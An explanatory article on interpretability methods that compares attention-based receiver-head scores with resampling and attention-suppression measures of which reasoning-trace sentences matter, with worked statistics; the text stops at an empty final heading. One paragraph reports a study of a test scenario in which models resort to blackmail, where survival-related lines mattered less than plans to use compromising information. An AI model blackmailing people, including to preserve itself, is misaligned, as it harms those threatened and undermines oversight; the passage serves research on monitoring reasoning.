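# How far attention scores and causal tests agree on which reasoning steps matter

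## What does it mean to say that one reasoning step matters more than another?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This text is the *reasoning trace*, and each sentence of it is one *step*, unless a source divides the text differently. Developers train models to do this because it improves their answers, especially in mathematics. The trace is in ordinary language, so it also looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, want to know which steps the answer actually depends on, and they have built several scores to measure this. Some scores come from the model's attention weights, which are numbers the network computes whenever it processes text. Others come from experiments in which researchers change the trace and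 observe what the model does next.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the scores these methods give. They scored the sentences in twenty traces from DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model, by resampling the trace from each sentence onward, by reading the model's attention scores, and by blocking attention to one sentence at a time.

### How a model rereads its own trace

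A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. When the model writes sentence 90, sentences 1 to 89 are part of its input, just as the user's question is.

The model rereads earlier text through attention. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, small units that bring in information from elsewhere in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights between 0 and 1 to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head blends information from those positions in those proportions. A weight of 0.3 on an earlier token means that 30 percent of that head's blend comes from that token's position. The model in *Thought Anchors* has 48 layers and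 1,920 heads, so every token has 1,920 sets of weights, and anyone using them to judge where the model attends has to choose which heads to rely on.

It is easy to show that earlier text affects later text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists with a near-certain entry, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, where Einstein appears over 99 percent of the time. They then inserted a line in the trace rejecting the expected entry for an absurd reason. Across fifty such questions, the expected entry still appeared in about 8 percent of answers from two of the models and 26 percent from the third.

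Because the software draws tokens at random, the same model given the same first forty sentences will finish the trace differently on different runs, sometimes with a different answer. Each continuation, sampled through to a final answer, is a *rollout*. If 70 of 100 rollouts from the same point reach one answer and 30 reach another, those counts estimate how likely the model was to reach each answer from that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that nobody should draw causal conclusions from a single trace, since it is only one of many the model could have written.

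Using the sentence as the unit is a compromise. Bogdan and colleagues chose it because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several reasoning steps. It also keeps the number of units manageable, since their traces average about 144 sentences but 4,200 tokens. Other researchers split traces at blank lines instead, which gives somewhat different steps.

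### Why anyone asks

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's reasoning trace on a competition geometry problem. At one point the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again. Much later it writes that the error may lie in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look alike. The researchers sampled rollouts from just before and just after each one to estimate the probability that the model would reach the same answer as in the original trace. The first remark did not change that probability. The second uncovered a sign error in the placement of a single point, and the probability rose from about 52 percent to about 94 percent.

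Reading alone does not reliably find the second kind of remark. Du and colleagues had language models judge the steps from the text, and even capable models fell well short of the best score that sampling noise would allow. In a plain-language summary of their work, Bogdan and Macar give a similar warning about people who judge a trace by eye.

A developer whose model got a problem wrong wants to find the sentence where the reasoning went wrong. The same need is more worrying for people who oversee AI systems, because they read traces for signs of bad intentions and may take the wrong sentence for the motive. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. The distribution of outcomes hardly changed in rollouts from which lines about the model's own survival had disappeared entirely, although a reader could naturally take those lines as the reason for the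 blackmail. Plans to use the compromising information had a larger effect.

In all of these cases, a step "matters" if it changes some outcome compared with some alternative. The outcome might be the final answer or a later sentence. For the final answer, Du and colleagues separate the probability of a *correct* answer from the probability of *the answer this trace gave*. A step that leads the model confidently into a mistake scores negatively on the first and positively on the second. The alternative might be that the model writes something else at that point, that the sentence is removed, or that it stays in the text but later text cannot attend to it.

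By this definition, a sentence can be true and useful and still not matter, because the model would have reached the same answer without it.

### Observing and intervening

A *correlational measure* records what happens without changing anything, while an *intervention* changes something and records what follows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence of a correlation between A and B does not show whether changing A changes B.

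Suppose a commuter drives home with the satnav on, and a camera that tracks her eyes counts forty glances at the screen and one at a yellow sign by the road. Covering the screen wouldn't change her route, because she has driven it for ten years. Removing the sign, which announces a closed bridge, would leave her in a queue at the river. The camera's count is accurate, but it measures where she looks, not what determines her route.

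A hidden common cause can mislead in the same way. The commuter both looks at the screen and brakes most at complicated junctions, so her glances and braking are correlated although neither causes the other. Joshi and colleagues point out that a correlation between A and B fits equally well with A causing B and with some third thing causing both.

Attention weights show how much of the information blended into a token came from each earlier position, but not whether anything later in the network used it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes, for neural networks in general, between information that an observer can find in a network's internal activity and information that the network causally uses. Bogdan and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their own attention score. They hypothesize only that heavy attention is a plausible way for an important sentence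 to exert its influence, and so might be a good sign that a sentence is important.

Not everyone considers correlational evidence, such as attention scores, inferior to causal tests. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that other sciences often rely on correlational analyses, and it aims to predict how a model will respond to new inputs without claiming to know what an intervention would do. That seems fair up to a point. If drivers' glances at yellow signs reliably came before detours, a traffic planner could use the glances to predict detours without knowing why the two were linked. But the planner would first have to check the glances against actual detours, just as attention scores have to be checked against the model's actual behavior.

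Joshi and colleagues' third question, which is harder than the other two, is whether changing A would have changed B for *this* input. "Counterfactual importance", one of the resampling scores in *Thought Anchors*, averages over many rollouts, so it shows how the odds shift when the sentence is removed. Despite its name, it cannot answer the third question, because it cannot show what would have happened in one particular run.

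### Direct and total effect

Suppose a trace contains these three sentences, in this order:

- A: "Each ticket costs 12 euros."
- B: "So five tickets cost 60 euros."
- C: "With the 5-euro booking fee, that makes 65."

One way to measure how much A influences C is to change A to "Each ticket costs 15 euros" and have the model regenerate everything after it. B then becomes 75 and C becomes 80, so the original C almost never appears. A's influence on C by all routes together is called the *total effect*.

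The other way is to change A and keep B word for word. The model's input then gives a price of 15 euros, followed by a total of 60 for five tickets. The model might respond to the contradiction, but more likely it takes the 60, adds 5 and writes 65, as before. The change in C, probably small, is the *direct effect*, the influence of A on C that does not pass through B. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines it more generally as the effect that remains when every intermediate variable is held constant. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, uses the standard word *mediator* for something in B's position.

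In the ticket example, the total effect is large and the direct effect is close to zero. If C had been "That is 60 euros, at 12 euros each", it would also have taken the price directly from A, and both effects would be large. The total and direct effects can even go in opposite directions. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019), a later paper reviewing Pearl's definitions, gives the contraceptive pill as an example. The pill directly raises a woman's risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers that risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. A study that measured only the total effect could find very little and miss both the direct and indirect effects.

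In a long trace, a sentence's total and direct effects can differ widely. Sentence 10 may influence sentence 100 through any of the 89 sentences between them. The two causal methods in *Thought Anchors* also differ in which effect they target. Resampling rewrites everything after a sentence, so it captures the total effect. Attention suppression keeps the later text fixed and blocks attention to the one sentence, which is meant to measure the direct effect.

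### Putting a number on the change

An intervention yields two sets of probabilities, one with the sentence and one without it, and a score reduces the difference to one number. When there are only two possible answers, subtraction is enough. Du and colleagues use it to give the useful self-check in the geometry problem a score of 0.42, because the probability rises from 52 to 94 percent. But a model may give a dozen different answers to a hard problem, and a prediction for the next token covers the whole vocabulary. For these cases Bogdan and colleagues use the *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

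The recipe for two distributions P and Q is to take each possible answer, multiply its probability under P by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under P and Q, and add up the results:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over answers of P(answer) × ln( P(answer) / Q(answer) )

Let P be the geometry trace just before the useful self-check, with 0.52 on the original answer and 0.48 on anything else. Let Q be the trace just after it, with 0.94 and 0.06. Then

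KL(P‖Q) = 0.52 × ln(0.52/0.94) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.06) ≈ −0.31 + 1.00 = 0.69

The other self-check changed nothing, so P and Q are the same. Every ratio is therefore 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0.

KL divergence is never negative, so it does not distinguish a sentence that pushed the model toward the right answer from one that pushed it equally hard toward a wrong one. It depends on the order of P and Q, and swapping them in the same example gives 0.43. It is also not proportional to the change in percentage points. A move from 52 to 62 percent, about a quarter as large as the one in the example, scores only 0.02. Rankings by KL divergence therefore put a few sentences with large effects far above the rest, while a sentence that shifts the probability by ten points ranks near the bottom with those that have no effect.

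### Why it matters whether the scores agree

Attention weights take almost no extra compute, because the model calculates them when it reads the finished trace, and a researcher only has to save and average them. Interventions take far more. With 100 rollouts for each sentence, a trace of 144 sentences needs more than 14,000 continuations, each of which may run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the result covers one trace of one problem. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intervention that needs less compute, and calls resampling "significantly more expensive" than methods that only run the model over existing text. Even so, cutting a trace and sampling continuations has become the standard counterfactual tool for this kind of work, according to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026).

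The trade-off is older than reasoning models. According to the survey by Mueller and colleagues, researchers in the early 2010s turned to fast correlational methods such as visualisations because networks had become too large to inspect closely, and interventions became popular around 2020, when networks were again growing quickly.

Resampling is practical for a study of twenty traces, but anyone monitoring a deployed model would have far too many traces to resample them all. Bogdan and Macar suggest treating the compute-heavy measurements as ground truth and using them to develop methods that need less compute and can scale. Attention scores are an obvious candidate, and whether they are good enough depends on how closely their ranking of the sentences matches the rankings from interventions.

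The attention score may still be good when the rankings don't match, because the rankings may reflect different kinds of effect. In the ticket example, a score that tracks direct effects should rank sentence A near the bottom of the influences on C, while a score that tracks total effects should rank it near the top. If two scores of the same kind of effect disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

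## How does each method turn a trace into scores?

Small choices in the calculation, such as which sentences to skip or where to take a logarithm, can make two scores disagree. Bogdan and colleagues computed all their scores on the same twenty traces, so a difference in traces can't explain a disagreement between the scores.

### The shared traces

In the version of their paper dated 25 June 2025, the researchers ran DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. They chose ten hard problems that the model got right in 25 to 75 percent of attempts, because a sentence can change the odds of an answer only while the answer is in doubt. For each problem they kept one trace that ended in the correct answer and one that ended in a wrong answer.

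The sample has only ten problems, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average trace length of 144 sentences runs from 117 to 172. The model also solves all ten problems only some of the time. This makes important sentences easier to find, but the results are weak evidence about traces on problems the model always solves.

All experiments sample tokens with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The temperature makes likely tokens even more likely to be drawn than under the model's raw probabilities, and the top-p limits each draw to the smallest set of tokens that holds 95 percent of the probability. Both settings reduce the variety among rollouts, so the resampling scores could differ at other settings.

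The researchers also left out the end of each trace. They analyzed nothing after the point from which more than 98 percent of rollouts reached the same answer, because they treated the model as having settled by then.

To compare what kinds of sentence each method favors, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight categories. The largest were active computation (33 percent of sentences), fact retrieval (20 percent), plan generation (16 percent) and uncertainty management (14 percent), which covers doubts and backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". The labels do not affect the scores. The researchers later repeated the resampling and the attention analysis, but not attention suppression, on the same ten problems with a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

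One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. The five base-16 digits correspond to four binary digits each, or 20 in total, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. In the correct trace, with the sentences numbered from 0, the model gets 20 in sentence 8. In sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, which leads it to 19 in sentence 41.

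### The receiver-head score

The receiver-head score uses only the attention weights from one pass of the model over the finished trace. Each attention head's weights form a table with a row and a column for every token. Bogdan and colleagues reduce this to a table with a row and a column for every sentence. The entry for a later sentence j and an earlier sentence i is the average weight over all pairs of one token from j and one from i.

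Because each entry is an average over token pairs, it depends on the length of the earlier sentence. Suppose every token of sentence j gives the earlier sentence i a total weight of 0.3. The entry is 0.01 if sentence i has 30 tokens and 0.06 if it has five. A short remark like "Let me check that" therefore scores higher than a long calculation that receives the same total attention.

The next step is to average down each column. The entries below the diagonal in column i show how much attention each later sentence gives to sentence i, and their mean is the sentence's *vertical-attention score* for that head:

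V(head, i) = average, over later sentences j at least four sentences after i, of the entry for (j, i)

The calculation skips the nearest sentences because heads attend strongly to text that is close by, and the researchers wanted to capture long-range connections. (An appendix describes the rule as omitting the four nearest sentences, which would start the average one sentence later. The difference can hardly matter in a trace of 144 sentences.)

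That gives 1,920 vertical-attention scores for every sentence, one per head. Most heads spread their attention over distant sentences fairly evenly, so an average over all of them would blur any preference. The researchers wanted the heads that concentrate on a few sentences, and to find them they used *kurtosis*, a standard measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values. For one head, x stands for the vertical-attention score of each sentence in turn:

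kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − mean)²]²

Raising a distance to the fourth power makes the largest distances count far more than the rest. If a head gives one sentence in a 100-sentence trace a score of 1 and all the others 0, the kurtosis of its scores is about 98. With ten sentences at 1, the kurtosis falls to about 8, and with fifty it is exactly 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

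Scaling all the scores by the same factor does not change their kurtosis. A head that gives nearly all its attention to neighboring words can therefore rank near the top if the little attention it sends further back is concentrated on a few sentences.

The researchers computed each head's kurtosis on every trace, averaged it over the traces and ranked the heads. The heads at the top are the *receiver heads*, and a sentence's receiver-head score is its average vertical-attention score across the top k of them:

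receiver-head score(i) = average of V(head, i) over the k heads with the highest kurtosis

The researchers set k to 16 when they compared categories of sentence, 32 in their close reading of the base-16 trace, and 64 when they compared the score with the causal measures. They also used 64 for the Llama model, because the differences between categories were clearer at that value. There is nothing wrong with trying several values, but k is a free choice, so the receiver-head score is really a family of scores.

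Heads that had high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have it on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67, which suggests that the ranking of heads is more than chance. The top 16 heads also tend to pick the same sentences. Within a trace, the vertical-attention scores of two of these heads correlate at 0.60 on average, not much higher than the 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Some of the agreement among receiver heads must therefore come from whatever makes ordinary heads agree. One possible source is a sentence's position in the trace, which the researchers acknowledge as a confounder.

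They also switched heads off to test whether receiver heads contribute to the model's performance. On 32 MATH problems, the intact model was right 64 percent of the time. Switching off the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, more than a quarter of the model's heads, cut accuracy to 28 percent, while switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers cut it to 37 percent. With 256 heads off, the gap was small (49 percent for the high-kurtosis heads and 53 percent for the others), and with 128 off, neither group's result differed significantly from the intact model's. This gives some support to the idea that heads with concentrated attention matter as a large group, but it is little evidence about the 16 to 64 heads whose attention goes into the score.

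### Attention suppression

Attention suppression also works on the finished trace, but it changes what the model can attend to. The model first reads the trace normally, and the researchers record its predicted probabilities for the next token at every position. They then block a sentence i, so that no later token can attend to its tokens in any layer or head. Usually they do this by excluding those tokens before each head scales its weights, so the weights on the other tokens still add up to 1. The model then reads the trace again with sentence i blocked. It generates no new text, so the later sentences don't change.

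At each later position there are now two predictions, one with sentence i available and one without it. The KL divergence between them measures how much the prediction at that position relied on the blocked sentence. To get from tokens to a later sentence j, the researchers take the logarithm of each divergence and then average:

suppression(i → j) = average, over the tokens in sentence j, of ln(KL divergence at that token)

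Taking logarithms before averaging can reverse the ranking. Suppose blocking sentence i produces divergences of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.001 and 2.0 at the four tokens of a later sentence A, and 0.05 at each of the four tokens of another later sentence B. The plain averages are 0.50 for A and 0.05 for B, so A appears to depend on sentence i ten times as strongly. The averages of the logarithms are −5.6 for A and −3.0 for B, so B ranks higher.

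Taking logarithms prevents one outlier token from determining the score of a whole sentence. But a calculation can depend on an earlier sentence only at the token where it copies a number, and logarithms also play down that dependence.

Blocking each sentence in turn fills a table with one entry for every pair of an earlier and a later sentence, about 10,300 pairs in a trace of average length. Bogdan and colleagues use the peaks in this table to infer the structure of the base-16 trace. Sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer of 20, strongly affects sentence 43, which gives the conflicting answer of 19, and sentence 66, where the model suggests that the leading zeros explain the difference. Sentence 32, which completes the conversion to decimal, strongly affects sentence 46, where the model decides to check its calculations, and sentence 59, where it finds them correct.

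Attention suppression isolates direct effects only at the level of the text. When sentence 12 is blocked, the text of sentences 13 to 42 stays fixed, so the result for sentence 43 excludes any effect of the model writing those sentences differently. But the model may still process them differently. With sentence 12 blocked, it computes something slightly different when it reads sentence 20, and that difference can affect sentence 43 through attention to sentence 20. The method therefore measures influence that doesn't pass through the wording of the sentences in between, which is a little broader than a strictly direct effect.

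The method also assumes, as the researchers state, that the predictions for individual tokens capture what a sentence means and that a model behaves roughly as usual when part of the text is hidden from it. Resampling needs neither assumption, so they checked suppression against it.

### Resampling the trace

To score sentence i by resampling, the researchers need two sets of 100 rollouts:

- In the set *without* the sentence, the model receives the trace up to the end of sentence i − 1. It writes a replacement, which the paper calls T, and continues to a final answer.
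- In the set *with* the sentence, the model receives the trace up to the end of sentence i and continues from there.

The rollouts with sentence i start from the same point as the rollouts without sentence i + 1, so one set can serve as both. The whole trace needs only one set of 100 rollouts per sentence, plus one more set at the end. A small drawback is that an unrepresentative set distorts the scores of two neighboring sentences.

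The model generates the replacement itself, so the replacement is text the model could have written at that point. Macar and colleagues found that such replacements have larger effects than ones written by hand or by another model, which the original model tends to ignore or correct.

The simplest score is the KL divergence from the distribution of final answers in the set without the sentence to the distribution in the set with it. Bogdan and colleagues call this *resampling importance*. The useful self-check in the geometry trace scored 0.69 on this measure.

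This simple score has a weakness because the model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, and a rollout that begins with a paraphrase shows very little about what would happen without the sentence. In the base-16 trace, sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal. One of the replacements the researchers list proposes the same conversion, and that rollout reached the right answer. Another drops the idea and starts from the first digit, which is 0110 in binary, and that rollout reached a wrong answer.

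The researchers therefore filter the replacements by meaning. A small separate model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts each sentence into a list of 384 numbers called an *embedding*, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have nothing in common. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. The score computed from the remaining rollouts is *counterfactual importance*:

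counterfactual importance(Sᵢ) = KL( answers without Sᵢ, given Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ ‖ answers with Sᵢ )

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence, Tᵢ is its replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

The filter can make a sentence that looked trivial look like one of the most important in the trace, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 90 percent of the rollouts with some sentence reach the answer 19. Without it, 70 of 100 replacements are paraphrases and lead to 19 just as often, while the other 30 take a different approach and lead to 19 only 40 percent of the time. Over all 100 rollouts, 75 percent reach 19, and the resampling importance is 0.09. Over only the 30 that differ in meaning, the counterfactual importance is 0.75.

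According to an appendix to the paper, the unfiltered score may instead overestimate sentences whose replacements are mostly similar. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because mixing in paraphrases can raise the divergence above the filtered value only if the paraphrases shift the answers more than the real alternatives do. Sampling noise could cause that in individual cases, but dilution, as in the example, seems the more likely error.

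The 0.8 threshold is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements across the whole dataset, so about half of all replacements count as different. If every replacement had been a close paraphrase, the median would have been higher and about half would still have counted as different. "Different in meaning" here means that a replacement is less similar to the original sentence than is typical for these traces.

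The half that passes is also spread unevenly across sentence types. Planning sentences and expressions of doubt are often replaced by sentences with a different meaning, while calculations and restatements of the problem are mostly replaced by similar ones. For a sentence in the middle of a calculation, only a handful of the 100 rollouts may pass, and the researchers warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

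If a wrong answer appears without the sentence but never with it, the score's formula divides by zero, so computing the score from counts requires giving unseen answers some small probability. The value chosen affects the score most for sentences that rule out an answer completely.

Replacing sentence i doesn't prevent the model from making the same point later, and reasoning models repeat themselves a lot. A sentence can therefore score low on counterfactual importance even if the answer depends on its content. Macar and colleagues have since developed two measures to address this. *Resilience* is the number of interventions needed before a sentence's content stays out of the rest of the trace, and *counterfactual++ importance* is the effect on the outcome once the content is absent.

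### From final answers to later sentences

The rollouts that show how a sentence affects the final answer also show how it affects the sentences in between. For this, Bogdan and colleagues ask how often a particular later sentence, F, still turns up. Each rollout words things differently, so they look for the sentence in the rollout that is most similar to F and count F as present if the similarity reaches 0.8. *Sentence-to-sentence importance* is a difference between two frequencies:

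importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears, with Sᵢ) − P(F appears, without Sᵢ, given Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

A score of 0.39 means F is 39 percentage points more likely to appear when sentence i is present. A negative score means sentence i makes F less likely.

The paper illustrates this with an incorrect trace on a problem about how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Sentence 12, a plan to count the 4s in the units place, raises the probability of sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. Sentence 63, where the model computes the difference as 89, raises the probability of the next sentence, a remark that the difference seems large, by 0.24. Influence can also be negative. Sentence 39 adds up the 4s, and having that total in the text lowers the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

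The formula uses only rollouts whose replacement differs in meaning, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses all the rollouts without the sentence, including those with paraphrases. In most cases, including the paraphrases would pull the scores toward zero, for the same reason as in the invented example above. The effect would be largest for calculations, whose replacements are mostly similar, so following the pseudocode instead of the formula could change the rankings as well as the sizes of the scores.

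Sentence-to-sentence importance and attention suppression each produce a table of scores for pairs of sentences, whereas the receiver-head method gives one score per sentence. To compare them, the researchers average each column of the tables, again leaving out the four nearest later sentences. For the resampling table, they first drop the minus signs, so that a sentence that strongly discourages later text counts as much as one that strongly encourages it. The averages measure a sentence's influence on distant later sentences. Counterfactual importance, which comes from the same rollouts as the resampling table, instead measures only its influence on the final answer.

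### What each method costs

The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need for one trace of average length, with 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens:

| Score | What the model has to do | Tokens, roughly | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score | Read the trace once | 4,200 read | One number per sentence |
| Attention suppression | Read the trace 144 times, plus once normally | 600,000 read | One number per pair of sentences |
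| Counterfactual and sentence-to-sentence importance | Write 14,400 rollouts | 30 million written | One number per sentence and one per pair |

The figure for resampling is the least certain. It assumes that cuts are spread evenly along the trace and that rollouts are about as long as the text they replace. The average rollout is then half a trace, or about 2,100 tokens, so 14,400 rollouts produce about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times the length of the original trace. All twenty traces together require about 600 million tokens.

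Token counts also understate the gap, because a model can read thousands of tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Suppression can take about half the work shown in the table, because blocking a sentence doesn't affect the text before it. Software can store the results for that part and recompute only what follows.

Computing attention scores can take a lot of memory. Across 1,920 heads, a trace of 4,200 tokens has about 17 billion attention weights, or 34 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the number grows with the square of the trace's length. Averaging over sentences one layer at a time avoids storing all the weights and leaves about 20 million numbers. The receiver heads also have to be found beforehand by reading a set of traces from the same model, but this is a small task that only has to be done once.

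Resampling could use fewer rollouts, but its estimates would be less precise. When the model reaches an answer about half the time, an estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an estimate from 25 has a standard error of 10. The filter on meaning also reduces precision, because it discards about half of the rollouts without the sentence, and nearly all of them for some calculations.

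*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes predicting importance from the model's internal activity. It reports that resampling scores require hundreds of rollouts per prompt, far fewer than the 14,400 in the table, and that even this takes too much compute to deploy at scale.

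## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

The receiver-head score and counterfactual importance are in different units, so the gap between a sentence's two scores has no meaning. The same problem arose earlier with *feature attribution* methods, which score how much each input to a model, such as a loan applicant's income, contributed to one prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods, and all but one thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Comparisons of sentence scores likewise start by ranking the sentences by each score.

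### Spearman correlation, worked by hand

The Spearman correlation, or rho, measures how similar two rankings of the same items are. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n sentences without ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In this example, a trace has six sentences, numbered by attention rank, so sentence 1 has the highest attention score. The table gives two invented rankings from resampling the trace, where rank 1 is the most important.

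| Sentence (= attention rank) | Resampling rank, case A | Squared difference | Resampling rank, case B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | | 26 | | 26 |

In both cases rho is 1 − (6 × 26) ÷ (6 × 35), or about 0.26. But in case A the two methods agree on the most important sentence, while in case B the top two sentences by resampling, 3 and 4, are both outside the top two by attention. Counting the pairs of sentences that the methods put in the same order doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the count is 9 of 15 in both.

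A rank correlation over all sentences does not measure whether two methods pick the same pivotal steps. A sentence ranked 1st by one method and 41st by the other lowers the correlation exactly as much as one ranked 100th and 140th. If most of a trace's 144 sentences have almost no effect, the correlation depends mostly on how the two methods order those sentences.

A low rho also indicates weaker agreement than it may seem to. The correlations in *Thought Anchors* are about 0.22. If two scores followed bell curves, a rho of that size would mean that they put a random pair of sentences in the same order about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

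### Whether the top sentences match

*Top-k overlap*, the number of sentences that appear in the top k of both rankings, directly measures agreement on the pivotal steps. Two unrelated rankings of the same n sentences would share k²/n of their top k on average, because each of the k sentences in one list has a k in n chance of being in the other.

If two rankings of six sentences are unrelated, their top twos share 4/6, or 0.67, sentences on average. The one shared sentence in case A is therefore hardly evidence of agreement, and six sentences are too few to settle the question. In a trace of 144 sentences, two unrelated top tens share 0.69 sentences on average and share four or more only about 0.2% of the time, so an overlap of four would be good evidence that the two methods agree on the top-ranked sentences.

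Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, and 84 percent of them called the top features the most critical information they used, while 72 percent also looked closely at the order of those features. Four of the study's six measures therefore use only the top k features. One of these, feature agreement, is the number of features that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Another, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. For a model that classified news articles, with words as features and k set to 11, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on rank agreement.

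Chance alone can produce high feature agreement. One dataset in the study has only seven features, and the researchers set k to 5. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 there, and unrelated methods would average 0.71. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that agreement between explanation methods grew with k, but some of that growth may be due to chance, because longer lists overlap more.

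*Rank-biased overlap* doesn't require choosing a single k. It takes the fraction of items that the two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages these fractions with more weight on the shorter lists. With the weights from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), case A scores 0.83 and case B scores 0.62, so unlike rho, this measure separates the two cases.

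Whether a method looks stable can depend on how its results are compared. Hwang and colleagues repeatedly ran SHAP, a popular feature attribution method that relies on random sampling, on the same model and input. The distance between the raw scores from different runs practically never exceeded a baseline for random variation. But differences in the top three features exceeded the baseline in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons for one type of neural network, depending on the dataset, because small changes in the scores were enough to reorder features with similar scores.

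### One trace at a time

Bogdan and colleagues compute their correlations separately for each trace and then average them. Pooling all the sentences into one ranking would mix differences between traces with differences between sentences within a trace.

Suppose one trace has 50 sentences and another has 250. Each sentence in the short trace tends to get more attention, because the attention is divided among fewer sentences. If the short trace also comes from a problem where the answer is in doubt throughout, its sentences will have higher resampling scores too. Pooling the sentences from both traces would then give a positive correlation even if the two scores were unrelated within each trace. Pooling can also hide a relationship. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) correlated properties of whole traces, such as their length, with whether the answer was right. On a set of graduate-level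 science questions, one model showed no significant correlation overall but did show one among questions of a single difficulty level.

Averaging over separate rankings is the usual practice elsewhere too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares ways of tracing a model's output back to its training documents, calculates Spearman correlation and rank-biased overlap for each test input, then averages them. But the average can hide a lot of variation, so studies should report the spread as well. Krishna and colleagues found that, for one neural network, 10 of their 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on several individual inputs. A correlation from a single trace is also imprecise. For two unrelated scores on 144 independent sentences, its standard error is about 0.08, and the true figure is probably larger because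 neighboring sentences are not really independent.

### Removing the effect of position

Computing the correlation within a trace doesn't remove the effects of a sentence's position. Bogdan and colleagues describe two such effects on attention scores. A late sentence competes for attention with more earlier text, which lowers its score. But all the text that follows it is close by, and heads attend more to recent text, which raises its score. The researchers see no reason for the two effects to cancel out. Their exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated their results, and their only correction was to skip the nearest sentences.

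If attention and resampling scores both fall along the trace, they will correlate even if they agree on nothing else. Resampling scores may fall, for instance, because the model gradually settles on an answer. If one score falls while the other rises, the trend will hide real agreement.

A *partial correlation* removes such a trend. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), a study of whether different models fail on the same questions, sets out the rank version. Applied to a trace, it has three steps:

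1. Rank the sentences by attention score, by resampling score and by position.
2. For each of the two scores, fit a straight line that predicts a sentence's rank from its position, and keep what is left over after subtracting the prediction.
3. Correlate the two sets of leftovers.

With a single control, the result follows from three ordinary correlations:

partial rho = (rho₁₂ − rho₁ₚ × rho₂ₚ) ÷ √((1 − rho₁ₚ²) × (1 − rho₂ₚ²))

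Here 1 and 2 stand for the two scores and p for position. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.22, and each correlates at −0.4 with position, so both tend to fall along the trace. The partial correlation is (0.22 − 0.16) ÷ 0.84, or 0.07. If one score instead correlates at +0.4 with position, the partial correlation is 0.45. The same raw correlation can therefore correspond to almost no agreement or quite a lot after controlling for position.

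Correcting for position with a straight line can remove too little, because two opposing pressures on attention could easily produce a curve, and part of the trend would then remain. It can also remove too much. If early plans really do matter more because everything else builds on them, subtracting the effect of position discards real agreement. Raw correlations are suited to testing whether attention can be used to find the important sentences at all, while partial correlations test whether it adds anything to what a sentence's place in the trace already predicts.

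### How noise limits agreement

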